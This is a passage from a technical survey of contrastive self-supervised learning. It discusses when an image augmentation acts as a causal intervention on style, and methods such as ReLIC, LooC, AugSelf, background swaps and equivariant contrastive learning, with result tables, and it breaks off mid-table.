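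Contrastive learning has the same weakness, with augmentations in place of environments, as in the earlier example where brightness and contrast always rise together. More varied augmentations solve that particular problem and cost much less than gathering photographs in another country. But cropping and recolouring a photograph doesn't change whether the cow stands in a meadow or on a beach.

With finite samples, invariant risk minimisation can fail to detect that a predictor is invariant. This may be less of a problem for ReLIC, because a program can make as many views of a training photograph as needed to measure invariance on that photograph very precisely. Whether the encoder is equally invariant on new photographs still depends on how many photographs it was trained on.

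ReLIC also lacks the labels and the division into sets that invariant risk minimisation uses. When Arjovsky and colleagues' two sets of cow photographs are labelled and kept apart, invariant risk minimisation can detect that grass is not a stable predictor of cows. ReLIC does not penalise the encoder for storing grass that looks the same in both views. If coat colour identifies a breed equally well in both sets, invariant risk minimisation does not rule it out, but ReLIC will push the encoder to discard it whenever the augmentations distort colour.

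## When does an augmentation act as an intervention?

ReLIC treats every augmentation as an intervention on style, and GCIL treats its changes to a graph's high frequencies the same way. Both assume that editing the finished data has the same effect as changing the process that produced it. We can use a structural causal model to work out when that is true.

### The same cow in a different style

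Von Kügelgen and colleagues interpret an augmented view as a counterfactual, meaning what this particular photograph would have looked like if its style had been different and nothing else had changed. In their SCM, noise $u_c$ determines the content $c$, style is $s := f_s(c, u_s)$, and the photograph is $x = f(c, s)$. Suppose the photograph shows a brown cow on green grass, and write $c^F$ and $u_s^F$ for the content and the style noise that produced it. We replace the equation for style with a new one, $\tilde f_s$, which may use fresh randomness $u_A$. Then we run the model again with the old noise:

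$$c^{CF} := c^F, \qquad s^{CF} := \tilde f_s(c^F, u_s^F, u_A), \qquad x^{CF} = f(c^{CF}, s^{CF})$$

In the counterfactual, the cow keeps her outline because the equation for content and its noise are unchanged. The intervention do($S$ = beach) alone describes a whole population of animals on sand. Contrastive learning needs the counterfactual because both images in a positive pair must show the same case.

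An augmentation program skips these steps and edits pixels without access to $c$ or $s$. Its output is therefore a counterfactual only if $f$ could have produced that image from the same content and some other style.

### Perfect interventions and shifts

An augmentation can replace the equation for style and still leave style dependent on content. Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two cases in *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*. A perfect intervention sets $s := \tilde u$, where $\tilde u$ is fresh noise, so style no longer depends on content. A shift sets $s := f_s(c, u_s) + \tilde u$, which adds noise to the old value, so style still depends on content.

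For example, let $c$ be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, with equal numbers of each. Let the greenness of the ground be $c$ plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.6. Each view receives its own intervention.

| Intervention on greenness | Accuracy of naming the animal from greenness alone | Correlation between the greenness of two views |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1.00 |
| Shift, standard deviation 0.8 | 84% | 0.68 |
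| Shift, standard deviation 2 | 68% | 0.25 |
| Perfect | 50% | 0.00 |

A shift adds noise to greenness but leaves its covariance with the animal unchanged. After a weak shift, the greenness of one view still predicts the greenness of its partner fairly well, so an encoder may still lower InfoNCE by storing it, whereas a perfect intervention makes one view's greenness useless for predicting the other's.

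Adding noise can sometimes amount to a perfect intervention. Rotating the hue by a few degrees only shifts it, but rotating it by an angle drawn uniformly from the whole colour wheel makes every hue equally likely, whatever the original was. The greenness of a meadow isn't circular, so it can't be randomised this way. Eastwood and colleagues consider the combination of content-dependent style and imperfect interventions "arguably the most realistic setting".

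### What has to hold

An edited picture is a counterfactual only if the altered factor does not cause the content. Suppose the label is whether a cow is well fed. A drought turns the pasture brown and makes her ribs show, so the pasture influences the content. If a program pastes her onto lush grass, her ribs still show, so the picture does not show how she would have looked if she had grazed there. The picture may still be useful for training, because visible ribs remain good evidence of her condition. But a set of such pictures contains more thin cows on lush grass than any real change of pasture would produce.

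Eastwood and colleagues also require that style factors do not cause one another, unless the interventions are perfect and so remove those causal links. Sunshine brightens a scene and sharpens its shadows, but brightening the pixels in software does not sharpen them.

The edit must also leave the causal factors intact. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, express this as a condition that they call intervention-augmentation equivariance. In the notation used here, it is

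$$\mathrm{aug}(f(c, s)) = f(c, do(s))$$

For an augmentation to act as an intervention on style, editing the finished image must give the same result as changing the style and then making the image. Rotating a scanned digit meets this condition, because turning the paper before scanning gives the same image. Cutting out a patch of a cow's flank does not, because no change of background or lighting would have removed the cow's outline.

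An augmentation can preserve the label and still make a classifier worse. An upside-down elephant is still an elephant, but Ilse and colleagues found that random rotations alone drastically reduced accuracy on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They argue that a classifier normally uses the fact that animals and people tend to be upright.

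Finally, the augmentations must cover the variation in the data the encoder will be used on. Ilse and colleagues tested this with simulated data in which five features depended on the label and five on the domain, meaning the source of each case. A hidden common cause linked domain and label during training but not during testing. They added random noise to some of the features and fitted a linear regression. The noise had to cover all five domain features for the regression's error to match that of one fitted to the label's features alone.

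Augmenting only some of the domain features still helped. Adding noise to at least three of them gave a lower error than no augmentation, even when the noise also damaged some of the label's features. The noise was a shift rather than a perfect intervention, so a strong shift can be enough when the model has a better predictor available.

### Crops leave the meadow in both views

SimCLR's crops and colour distortions do not vary a meadow background enough to count as an intervention on it, because both views usually still show grass. Cropping is also a poor substitute for moving the object. On Causal3DIdent, the encoder lost much of the information about the object's class when cropping was the only augmentation, but not when the object was moved instead.

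Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, edited the background in three ways. One was to replace it with a plain grey of random brightness. Another was to replace it with the background of a different photograph from the batch, which comes close to a perfect intervention because the new background is chosen without regard to the animal.

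The last method, called background swaps, also adds a negative whose background matches the current view. If $q$ is the view, $m_q$ a mask that is 1 on its foreground and 0 elsewhere, and $r$ a random photograph, the new negative is

$$m_q\, r + (1 - m_q)\, q$$

An encoder that relies on the meadow will confuse this negative with the true partner. But in this formula, the pixels of $r$ fill a cow-shaped hole, so the negative has the cow's silhouette as well as the meadow. That could also discourage the encoder from using outlines, although the results suggest that any harm was smaller than the benefit.

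Ryali and colleagues found the foregrounds without labels by training a salient-object detector, starting from a network pretrained with BYOL. The result held even when the masks were quite inaccurate.

Background augmentation raised ImageNet accuracy by about 1 to 2 points for MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV. The best encoder reached 76.1%, close to the 76.4% of a network trained with labels. With only 1% of the labels, background swaps added 4.0 points to MoCo-v2's accuracy. The encoders also did better on ImageNet-9, a test that recombines foregrounds and backgrounds.

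Surprisingly, the background augmentations raised accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful clue to the class, yet brought no gain when Ryali and colleagues trained a network with labels. A possible explanation for both results is that a particular meadow identifies an individual photograph far better than it identifies a species. The meadow is therefore a stronger shortcut for matching views than for naming animals, and removing it makes the encoder learn more about the animal. If so, background augmentation helps partly by reducing feature suppression.

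The detector now decides what counts as content, which would not suit the ecologist who wants to judge the pasture.

### The same object in generated scenes

Image generators can supply backgrounds that no photograph in the collection contains. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, July 2026) uses generated backgrounds to make positive pairs. A detector, given the class label, draws a box around the object, and a segmentation model then outlines it. The image generator FLUX.1-Fill paints a new background, such as a misty lake or a forest floor, from a text prompt. Each training photograph yields up to four variants.

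Two variants of the same object in different scenes form a positive pair. The researchers train a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on these pairs with InfoNCE for 10 epochs. They then fine-tune the encoder with labels for 6 epochs, using GroupDRO after a two-epoch warm-up. GroupDRO gives the most weight to whichever group of images, such as water birds on land, currently has the highest loss.

Yadav and colleagues report accuracy on the worst group. In Waterbirds, the test images show birds on mismatched backgrounds. In MetaShift, the training images show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and the test images show both on shelves. The NICO++ subset contains foxes and wolves, with autumn and dim scenes that appear only at test time.

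| Method | Group labels used for | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| GroupDRO | training and validation | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| DFR (retrains only the last layer) | validation | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| DaC (recombines parts of images) | validation | 92.4 | 78.3 | 84.9 |
| DDB (generates changed objects) | validation | 88.4 | 78.2 | 80.9 |
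| Yadav and colleagues | training and validation | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

The new method scores highest on every dataset, but its lead is only 0.1 points on Waterbirds and NICO++, well within the variation between runs. Its lead on MetaShift is larger, at 3.4 points, though the standard deviation there is 2.2. The closest competing methods also needed less information, because they used group labels only for validation.

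In the Waterbirds ablations, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.5% to 89.6% without the contrastive stage, to 87.7% without the warm-up, and to 85.8% when all layers had the same learning rate during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning recipe therefore mattered more than the generated pairs. Adding generated images without the contrastive stage may even have hurt, since GroupDRO scored 91.6% in the main comparison without any. The ablations also didn't test a contrastive stage with ordinary SimCLR pairs, which would have separated the effect of the new backgrounds from that of extra pretraining.

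It is also unclear how the variants were labeled. Yadav and colleagues write that the prompt determines a variant's background label, with two water prompts and two land prompts for every bird. That should produce about 7,500 images of land birds on water, but their table lists 920. This is exactly five times the original number, which is the count we would expect if every variant had kept its source image's label. If training used those labels, GroupDRO was balancing the wrong groups.

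Generation can also alter the object. If the mask misses a bird's legs, the generator will paint over them. To limit this, Yadav and colleagues paste the original object back into the scene, first shrinking and blurring the mask so that the object blends in. The generator therefore still partly determines the object's edges. The object also keeps its original lighting, so a bird photographed at noon may stand beside a lake at sunrise.

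As a further check, the program runs the detector again on each finished picture and discards any in which the detector no longer finds the object. This check can miss a change to the beak that distinguishes one bird species from another, because the detector still finds a bird. It can also restore a link between object and background. A white hare is harder to detect on snow than on grass, so the program may discard more of the pictures with snow.

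On MetaShift, the prompts depend on the animal. According to the appendix, they place cats outdoors and dogs indoors to create the combinations that are rare in training. This reverses the correlation between animal and setting instead of removing it, and two generated views of one cat may both be outdoors.

### Algorithms whose steps are known

Researchers can check the true process behind an algorithm's output by running the algorithm, but they can't check the process that produced a photograph. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2023) uses this advantage in Hint-ReLIC, a method that trains graph neural networks to imitate classical algorithms.

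Suppose an algorithm sorts the list [4, 2, 7] by comparing neighbours from the left. Its first step compares 4 with 2 and swaps them. Adding 9 at the end leaves this step unchanged, but inserting 9 after the 4 changes it, because the algorithm then compares 4 with 9 and swaps nothing. In the causal model, 4 and 2 determine the next step, and the rest of the list can vary without affecting it. Adding 9 at the end is therefore a valid intervention, which can be confirmed by running the algorithm on both lists.

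The test also depends on the details of the algorithm. A version that started from the right would compare the last two numbers first, so adding a number at the end would change its first step.

Training data for these networks include hints, which record the algorithm's state after each step. Earlier methods trained the network to predict the hints. Hint-ReLIC instead applies a ReLIC-style loss to the hints' representations. In a search through a graph, for example, a hint might record that the search reached node 4 from node 2. Hint-ReLIC adds nodes that do not affect this step. The loss makes the representation of the pair (4, 2) similar in the original and enlarged graphs, and different from the representations of pairs that link node 4 to other nodes from which the search might have reached it. These other pairs are the negatives, and they come from the same problem rather than from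 other examples in the batch.

Bevilacqua and colleagues trained on small problems and tested on larger ones. They also added hints with reversed pointers, so that each node records which nodes point to it. The table gives the average test score, in per cent, for the 17 algorithms with complete results, and the individual scores for three of them.

| Training | Average | Heapsort | Strongly connected components | Binary search |
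|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 83.2 | 68.5 | 57.6 | 93.2 |
| Hint prediction | 78.9 | 32.1 | 38.5 | 74.6 |
| Hint prediction, reversed pointers | 80.4 | 49.1 | 31.4 | 50.4 |
| Contrastive loss, reversed pointers | 92.3 | 89.4 | 75.8 | 87.5 |
| Contrastive loss and KL penalty, reversed pointers | 93.0 | 95.2 | 76.8 | 89.7 |

The contrastive loss raised the average by about 12 points, and the KL penalty, which distinguishes ReLIC from InfoNCE, added 0.7. The penalty's largest gain was on heapsort, where scores varied widely between runs. Bevilacqua and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is not the main source of the improvement, although their invariance proof relies on it. As with images, most of the benefit comes from suitable pairs.

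The pairs were not always valid interventions. For all the sorting algorithms, Bevilacqua and colleagues added items to the end of the list and assumed that the steps stayed the same. They note that this is exact only for insertion sort. Yet performance improved most on heapsort, where the extra items can change the steps. The enlarged problems were also at most one node bigger than the largest training problem, so they did not cover the sizes used in testing.

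Invalid edits with poor coverage can therefore still be useful. Here, the loss trained the network to ignore items that don't affect the current step, and larger problems contain more such items. The success on heapsort does not support the causal model, because the model's assumption was known to be false for that algorithm.

### Choosing augmentations when the spurious factor is unknown

Bevilacqua and colleagues knew which part of the input mattered, and Ryali and colleagues assumed it was the foreground. Researchers often don't know what the spurious factor is, but do know which hospital or camera each example came from. Ilse and colleagues use these sources as domain labels to choose augmentations.

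One method for choosing augmentations trains a separate classifier for each of ten augmentations to predict the domain from the augmented images. It selects the augmentation that makes the domain hardest to predict, along with any others that do about equally well. It then trains the classifier for the actual task with the selected augmentations.

The experiments test this on handwritten digits at different angles, digits with misleading colours, and PACS. The table gives accuracy in per cent on domains absent from training.

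| Data | No augmentation | All ten augmentations | Selected augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7 | 70.5 | 95.9 (rotation) |
| Coloured digits | 17.1 | 65.4 | 74.1 (hue and translation) |
| PACS | 67.1 | 58.8 | 74.9 (brightness, contrast, saturation and hue) |

Using every augmentation was worse than using none on two of the three datasets. For the coloured digits, the score of 74.1 is close to the highest possible from shape alone, because the researchers had flipped a quarter of the labels at random. On PACS, most of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%.

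The selection step needs no task labels, so it could also choose augmentations for contrastive training, although these experiments were all supervised. But it measures only whether an augmentation removes information about the domain, which turning every picture black would do perfectly. And if cows are common in one country and camels in another, making the animal unrecognizable also makes the country harder to predict.

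In the coloured digits example, the two training domains contain the same shapes and colours in almost equal shares. They differ only in how often colour agrees with shape, 65% of the time in one and 70% in the other. If the domains were equally common, even the best possible classifier could identify the domain of only 52.5% of the images. Destroying either colour or shape would reduce its accuracy to chance, so domain labels alone don't indicate which of the two to destroy. The method worked because the list of augmentations included one that strongly altered hue and none that erased shape.

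A factor that varies between domains may still be worth keeping. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied photographs of wild animals taken by fixed cameras. The exact arrangement of trees in front of a camera is spurious, but the habitat helps identify the animal, because an African elephant, for example, is very unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest. Habitat helps most when the animal is blurred or hidden.

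They pasted animals onto new backgrounds in two ways and scored a supervised classifier by macro F1, which gives every species equal weight.

| Backgrounds for pasted animals | Score on the training cameras | Score on new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| No pasting | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| Any training camera | 47.1 | 34.7 |
| Only cameras that also recorded the species | 50.2 | 36.5 |

Pasting onto any background is close to a perfect intervention. The restricted version worked better, and it changes the trees but roughly preserves the link between species and habitat. Bird recordings showed the same pattern. The score on new microphones was 27.8 without pasting, 33.7 with calls pasted onto recordings from any region, and 37.8 with calls pasted only onto recordings from the same region. So a perfect intervention is not always the best augmentation when the correlation it removes will still hold in use.

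Gao and colleagues explain the difference with a linear regression in which each domain has its own values for $p$ background features, of which only a few are useful. With unlimited data from each of $D$ domains, randomising all the background features costs a fixed amount of extra error, $K$, however many domains there are. Without augmentation, the expected extra error is at least

$$K\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right) \qquad \text{when } D < p$$

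because a model with few domains can mistake their accidental details for useful features. Randomising only the spurious features avoids both problems, and the extra error then shrinks roughly as $\log D / D$. Take 200 domains, 5 useful features and 500 spurious ones, and let the features vary ten times as much between domains as within them. The theorems then give an extra error of at least $0.60K$ without augmentation, exactly $K$ when everything is random, and at most about $0.06K$ when only the spurious features are.

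In the experiments, however, pasting onto any background still beat no augmentation. Simulations with fewer examples reproduced this when there were few domains, which suggests that it happens because real datasets are finite.

Domain labels can suggest which features to examine, but deciding which to randomise takes further knowledge. For the camera photographs, Gao and colleagues used species labels to find suitable backgrounds. For tissue slides from different hospitals, they relied on knowing that laboratories stain slides differently. Randomly varying the stain colours gave 90.5% accuracy at detecting tumours in slides from an unseen hospital, compared with 75.3% for the best other method they tested. The benefit was smaller for a large pretrained CLIP model, which improved from 96.0% to 97.1%.

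Without domain labels, one can try to use the model itself to choose what to change. *Proactive Pseudo-Intervention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) does this for classifiers trained with labels. It computes a saliency map, which marks the pixels that contribute most to a prediction, and masks those pixels. The loss then penalises the model if it still predicts the original class. To stop the model from learning to detect masks, the method also masks each image using the map from a different image, and the model must still predict the correct class. Another loss term keeps the maps small.

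Wang and colleagues report better predictions on data from new sources, and maps that mostly cover birds instead of the rocks and reeds around them. But the masking loss does not itself favour the bird. If a model recognises a species only by the rocks, masking the rocks changes its answer and so lowers the loss. The preference for small maps may favour the bird when it takes up less of the picture than the rocks, but it would favour the rocks in a close-up of the bird.

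## How can an encoder keep what its augmentations vary?

Colour distortion encourages an encoder to ignore colour. This suits recognising car models, since the same model is sold in several colours, but it can harm bird identification, where plumage colour may be the best evidence. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train with an augmentation and still keep information about the factor it varies.

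Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference*, define when it is safe to ignore a change. Let $g(x, \theta)$ be the image $x$ after an alteration with setting $\theta$, and let $f_Y$ be the mechanism that produces the label from the image and noise $u$. If the label has no other causes, ignoring the alteration is safe when

$$f_Y(x, u) = f_Y(g(x, \theta), u) \quad \text{for all } x, \theta, u$$

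Rotation meets this condition if the label is "cat" or "dog", but not if the label records whether the animal is lying on its side. If we know nothing about $f_Y$, only a representation that gives every image its own value is certain to be safe. Such a representation discards no information, so it doesn't simplify the images.

Keeping style can also reduce accuracy when conditions change. In the earlier example of blurred animals on clear ground, shape identified the animal 70% of the time and the ground identified it 90% of the time. A classifier that relies on the ground therefore does better than one that uses only shape, as long as the ground matches the animal in more than 70% of the new photographs. If it might match less often than that, a representation that contains only content is safer. But if someone can label a few of the new photographs, keeping style has an advantage, because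 they can retrain a linear probe to ignore the ground, but no probe can recover what the encoder has discarded.

### A separate space for each augmentation

LooC (leave-one-out contrastive learning) gives the encoder several projection heads, each with its own output space. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) train one space to be invariant to every augmentation, as in standard contrastive learning, and each of the others to be invariant to all augmentations but one.

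Suppose the augmentations are rotation and colour distortion. For each photograph, the program makes a first view $q$ and three more views. One of them, $k_c$, has the same colour distortion as $q$ but a new rotation. Another has the same rotation but a new colour distortion, and the last shares neither setting. In the colour space, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{q \cdot k_c/\tau}}{e^{q \cdot k_c/\tau} + \sum_{k \in K} e^{q \cdot k/\tau} + \sum_{k \in N} e^{q \cdot k/\tau}}$$

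where each symbol now stands for a view's vector in that space, $K$ contains the other two views of the same photograph, and $N$ contains views of other photographs. Ordinary InfoNCE has no sum over $K$. Here, views of the same bird in different colours are negatives, so the encoder has to record colour to tell them apart. All the heads share one encoder, whose representation must therefore supply both the colour and the features that survive a change of colour.

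Xiao and colleagues first tested this with rotation, using MoCo-v2 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A linear probe on the ordinary encoder identified which of four orientations a photograph was in with 61.1% accuracy. Adding rotation to the augmentations reduced this to 43.3%, while LooC with rotation reached 65.2%. Adding rotation also lowered object recognition accuracy from 81.0% to 79.4%, and LooC recovered only half of that loss, reaching 80.2%.

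They then trained a version with spaces for colour, rotation and texture, and gave a linear classifier different combinations of those spaces. The iNaturalist column measures transfer to a new task, using a new classifier trained to identify about 1,000 species. The last column measures accuracy under distribution shift, using a classifier trained only on clean photographs and tested on damaged ones.

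| Spaces available to the classifier | ImageNet subset | iNaturalist species | Damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant to everything | 78.5 | 38.5 | 48.0 |
| The same, plus colour | 79.7 | 42.9 | 47.1 |
| The same, plus rotation | 81.5 | 41.4 | 52.6 |
| The same, plus texture | 80.3 | 43.0 | 44.1 |
| All four | 82.2 | 45.9 | 48.0 |

Adding the texture space raised accuracy on clean photographs and on species, but lowered it by 3.9 points on damaged photographs. Xiao and colleagues explain that the classifier comes to depend on texture because it is a strong clue to ImageNet classes, so accuracy falls when noise and blur corrupt the texture. Rotation is also a kind of style, and adding it helped in all three columns, so style is not always the less reliable part of a representation.

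Some of the benefit comes from more heads and more augmentations. MoCo-v2 with the same augmentations and several ordinary heads scored 80.8, 43.4 and 48.3 in the three columns. Separate spaces scored 1.4 points higher than this baseline on the ImageNet subset and 2.5 higher on transfer to species, but 0.3 lower on damaged photographs.

Other fields have adopted the design. *Seasonal Contrast* (2021) uses it for satellite images, with one space that records seasonal changes and another that records artificial ones. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) applies it to music.

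### Keeping the spaces from repeating one another

Nothing in LooC's loss stops each space from storing its own copy of the content, since every pair of matching views shares the content. Eastwood and colleagues add a term that discourages such copies. They divide the augmentations into $M$ groups and use $M+1$ kinds of pair. The views in pair 0 share no augmentation settings, while those in pair $m$ share the settings of group $m$. The encoder and its heads minimise

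$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m=0}^{M} \lambda_m \mathcal{L}^{\text{inv}}(Z_m, Z'_m) + \mathcal{L}^{\text{ent}}(Z, Z') + \mathcal{L}^{\text{ent}}(Z_0, Z'_0)$$

In the first term, $Z_m$ and $Z'_m$ hold the outputs in space $m$ for a batch of pairs of kind $m$. In the second, $Z$ and $Z'$ hold the concatenated outputs of all the spaces for every kind of pair. The third also covers every kind of pair but uses only the outputs in space 0. When SimCLR is the base method, $\mathcal{L}^{\text{inv}}$ is the alignment part of its loss and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{ent}}$ is the uniformity part, each averaged over the batch.

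The alignment term makes space $m$ invariant to every augmentation outside group $m$. Joint uniformity penalises redundancy between the spaces, so copying the content into the colour space doesn't lower the loss. The last term keeps the content in space 0. Without it, the encoder could spread the content across all the spaces.

The weights $\lambda_m$ also help with a problem seen in von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations, where the encoder put style into spare output dimensions. Eastwood and colleagues raise each weight during training until the views almost agree in the corresponding space. They tested this on drawings of coloured shapes, using a single space meant to hold only content. With a fixed weight, the output predicted style with an average $R^2$ of 0.75 under weak augmentation and 0.38 under strong. With the rising weight, these figures fell to 0.08 and 0.04, and the output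 still predicted the shape perfectly.

They also prove that the method can recover each style factor separately. Pairs of kind $m$ share only the content $c$ and one altered style factor $\tilde{s}_m$, so by the argument of the 2021 theorem, perfect alignment makes the output in space $m$ a function of those two alone. If the joint output is perfectly uniform, the output in space $m$ is also independent of the output in space 0. Since space 0 holds $c$, the output in space $m$ cannot depend on $c$ and is an invertible function of $\tilde{s}_m$.

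The last step requires the content and the altered style factors to be independent of one another. Perfect interventions ensure this, but shifts do not if style depends on content. In that case, Eastwood and colleagues think the style factors probably can't be recovered.

On ImageNet, they used one space for crops and flips and another for changes to colour and sharpness. They then averaged the scores of linear models on 13 other tasks, such as identifying flowers and locating parts of birds.

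| Training | ImageNet, after the head | 13 tasks, after the head | ImageNet, before the head | 13 tasks, before the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 56.5 | 47.9 | 68.1 | 68.9 |
| SimCLR, then fine-tuned with separate spaces | 57.8 | 48.8 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| Separate spaces from the start | 49.0 | 50.6 | 61.7 | 62.6 |

Training with separate spaces from the start improved transfer by 2.7 points for features taken after the projection heads, but lowered it by 6.3 points for features taken before them. Ordinary SimCLR already keeps much of the style before the heads, so the information the method restored was missing mainly from the layer after them, which people discard. All 13 tasks test transfer rather than distribution shift.

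### Predicting what the program did

Another approach keeps ordinary contrastive training and adds the task of predicting how the views were altered. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes one version, AugSelf, in which a small network receives the representations of both views and predicts the difference between their augmentation settings.

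If the program brightens one view by 20% and darkens the other by 10%, the network has to predict the gap of 30 points. It can do so only if each representation records how bright its view is. For crops, the target is the difference in position and size. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{invariance}} + \lambda \sum_{a} \mathcal{L}_a\big(\phi_a(f(v_1), f(v_2)),\; \omega_{a,1} - \omega_{a,2}\big)$$

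where $\omega_{a,1}$ and $\omega_{a,2}$ are the settings of augmentation $a$ for the views $v_1$ and $v_2$, $\phi_a$ is the small network, and $\mathcal{L}_a$ is its prediction error. The two tasks can coexist because alignment acts after the projection head, while the prediction uses the representation before it.

The main test used SimSiam, a method without negatives that learns to predict the representation of one view from the other. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on STL-10 photographs and used a linear probe to identify flower species. Accuracy rose from 59.2% to 72.2% with AugSelf. Predicting colour changes alone gave 71.1%, and predicting crops alone gave 62.1%, so most of the gain came from predicting colour changes. With a larger network trained on the ImageNet subset, accuracy rose much less, from 88.1% to 90.7%.

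This can be consistent with Ericsson and Gouk's finding that colour distortion helped with flowers. Distortion can stop an encoder from matching views by colour alone, even if removing colour completely would reduce accuracy later. AugSelf is meant to prevent this matching without removing the colour information.

A more direct test supports this interpretation. Lee and colleagues rearranged the red, green and blue channels of photographs into one of the six possible orders, and trained a probe to identify the order from the representation. The probe's accuracy was 24.7% with the ordinary representation and 60.5% with the one trained with AugSelf, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

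Keeping colour did little harm on the Cars dataset, where the task does not need it. Across two base methods and two training collections, AugSelf improved recognition in three cases and lowered it by 0.7 points in the fourth. A probe with enough labelled examples can apparently ignore the extra information. The evaluation covered transfer to 11 datasets and tasks with few labels, but it did not test a shift that reverses the relation between colour and label.

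### Representations that change predictably

The general name for a representation that responds to a change in a fixed way is equivariant. In Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021), *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, the definition is

$$f(T_g(x)) = T'_g(f(x)) \quad \text{for all } x$$

where $T_g$ is a change to the image, such as a quarter turn, and $T'_g$ is a corresponding change to the representation. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ does nothing. If $T'_g$ instead moves the representation, the encoder still records which way up the picture is.

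Dangovski and colleagues encourage this by adding a prediction task to the contrastive loss. The program rotates a view by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and a small network has to identify the angle from that view alone. Unlike AugSelf, this task provides no second view for comparison, so it works only because photographs have a usual way up. To detect that a cow is upside down, the network must locate the legs, which may also help it to recognise cows.

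On CIFAR-10, a linear probe on SimCLR's representation scored 92.0%. Training the encoder to predict rotations as well raised this to 94.1%, while adding rotation to the usual augmentations lowered it to 86.3%. Training half of the representation to ignore rotation and the other half to record it gave 91.3%, slightly below the baseline. This counts against using separate spaces for every augmentation, at least for object recognition. On ImageNet, predicting rotations improved accuracy by 1.0 point after 100 epochs and 0.6 after 800. These experiments measure accuracy on the same dataset used for training, so they don't test transfer or distribution shift.

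Only some changes are worth predicting. In a preliminary comparison on CIFAR-10, predicting vertical flips, blur and colour inversion helped, but the encoder did better when trained to ignore horizontal flips and greyscale. Dangovski and colleagues suggest that the changes worth predicting are those that disturb the natural state of the data. For example, a vertical flip turns a cow upside down, which looks unnatural, while a horizontal flip leaves it looking normal.

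Predicting an augmentation is therefore different from preserving a causal factor. In an experiment on crystals that control light, shifting the crystal's pattern did not change the property to be predicted. Yet training the encoder to record the shift reduced the error slightly, from 0.987% to 0.974%, whereas training it to ignore the shift gave 0.999%. Predicting the shift seems to have helped by making the encoder learn about the pattern.

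Predicting a change makes an encoder sensitive to it, but does not guarantee that the representation moves in a fixed way. *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* (2024) accordingly measures equivariance by the mutual information between the representation and the change. Building the property into the network gives a stronger guarantee. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) does this for world models, which predict what an agent will observe after an action. Its encoder $E$ and predictor $P$ satisfy

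$$E(g \cdot x) = \rho(g)E(x), \qquad P(\rho(g)z, \sigma(g)a) = \rho(g)P(z, a)$$

where $z$ is the representation, $a$ the action, and $\rho(g)$ and $\sigma(g)$ are the matching changes to each. If the scene and the action both turn by 90 degrees, the predicted outcome turns with them. One block of the representation rotates and another stays fixed, so the model has both the orientation and a description that ignores it. For flat images the equation for $E$ holds to the precision of the computer, and for three-dimensional data to about one part in 10,000. But a network can have this guarantee only for changes its designers can describe mathematically, such as rotations. Nobody has a comparable formula for replacing a meadow with a beach.

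### Different invariances at different depths

The layers of an encoder don't all have to ignore the same things. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) divides the network into stages and applies a contrastive loss at each. It makes several pairs of views, each with one more type of augmentation than the pair before. If one stage receives views that differ only in their crops, its loss doesn't directly push it to discard colour, even if another stage receives views that also differ in colour.

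The method also attaches a description of the augmentation settings to the features being compared. If the comparison accounts for the program having darkened one view, training puts less pressure on the encoder to discard brightness. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* reports better transfer to classification, detection and segmentation.

The idea fits Bordes and colleagues' finding that different factors were easiest to read at different layers. It also means users may have to choose which layer to take the representation from, and a probe on the last layer alone could miss information that an earlier layer preserved.

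### Augmentations that sometimes destroy the answer

The methods so far treat the loss of a factor as a problem to fix, but Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) argue in *Feature Dropout* that occasionally destroying a feature can be useful, even when a later task needs it. They point out that common augmentations make little sense as a list of things an encoder should ignore. An encoder that fully ignored brightness changes could not tell any photographs apart, because repeated brightening turns every photograph white. Researchers could make an encoder ignore colour by converting all the photographs to greyscale, but they avoid this because colour is useful.

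Their alternative explanation is that augmentations stop one easy feature from suppressing the others. Suppose each photograph has a handwritten digit printed on it, and the program makes the digit unreadable in 30% of views. Both views show the digit in only $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of pairs. In the other 51%, the encoder has to use the photograph to match the views. The digit still appears often enough that the encoder learns it too.

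To create such augmentations automatically, Tamkin and colleagues trained a network, called a viewmaker, against the encoder. The viewmaker alters each image to make the contrastive loss as high as possible, within a limit on the total change to the pixels. Robinson and colleagues' implicit feature modification similarly alters the encoder's outputs. Because a viewmaker changes the image itself, people can see which features it obscures. Tamkin and colleagues' viewmaker learned to scribble over the digits.

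The experiments used SimCLR on CIFAR-10 photographs with shapes, digits or letters printed on them. The table gives a linear probe's accuracy in recognising the object in the photograph and the printed symbol.

| Training images | Object, standard augmentations | Object, viewmaker | Symbol, standard augmentations | Symbol, viewmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
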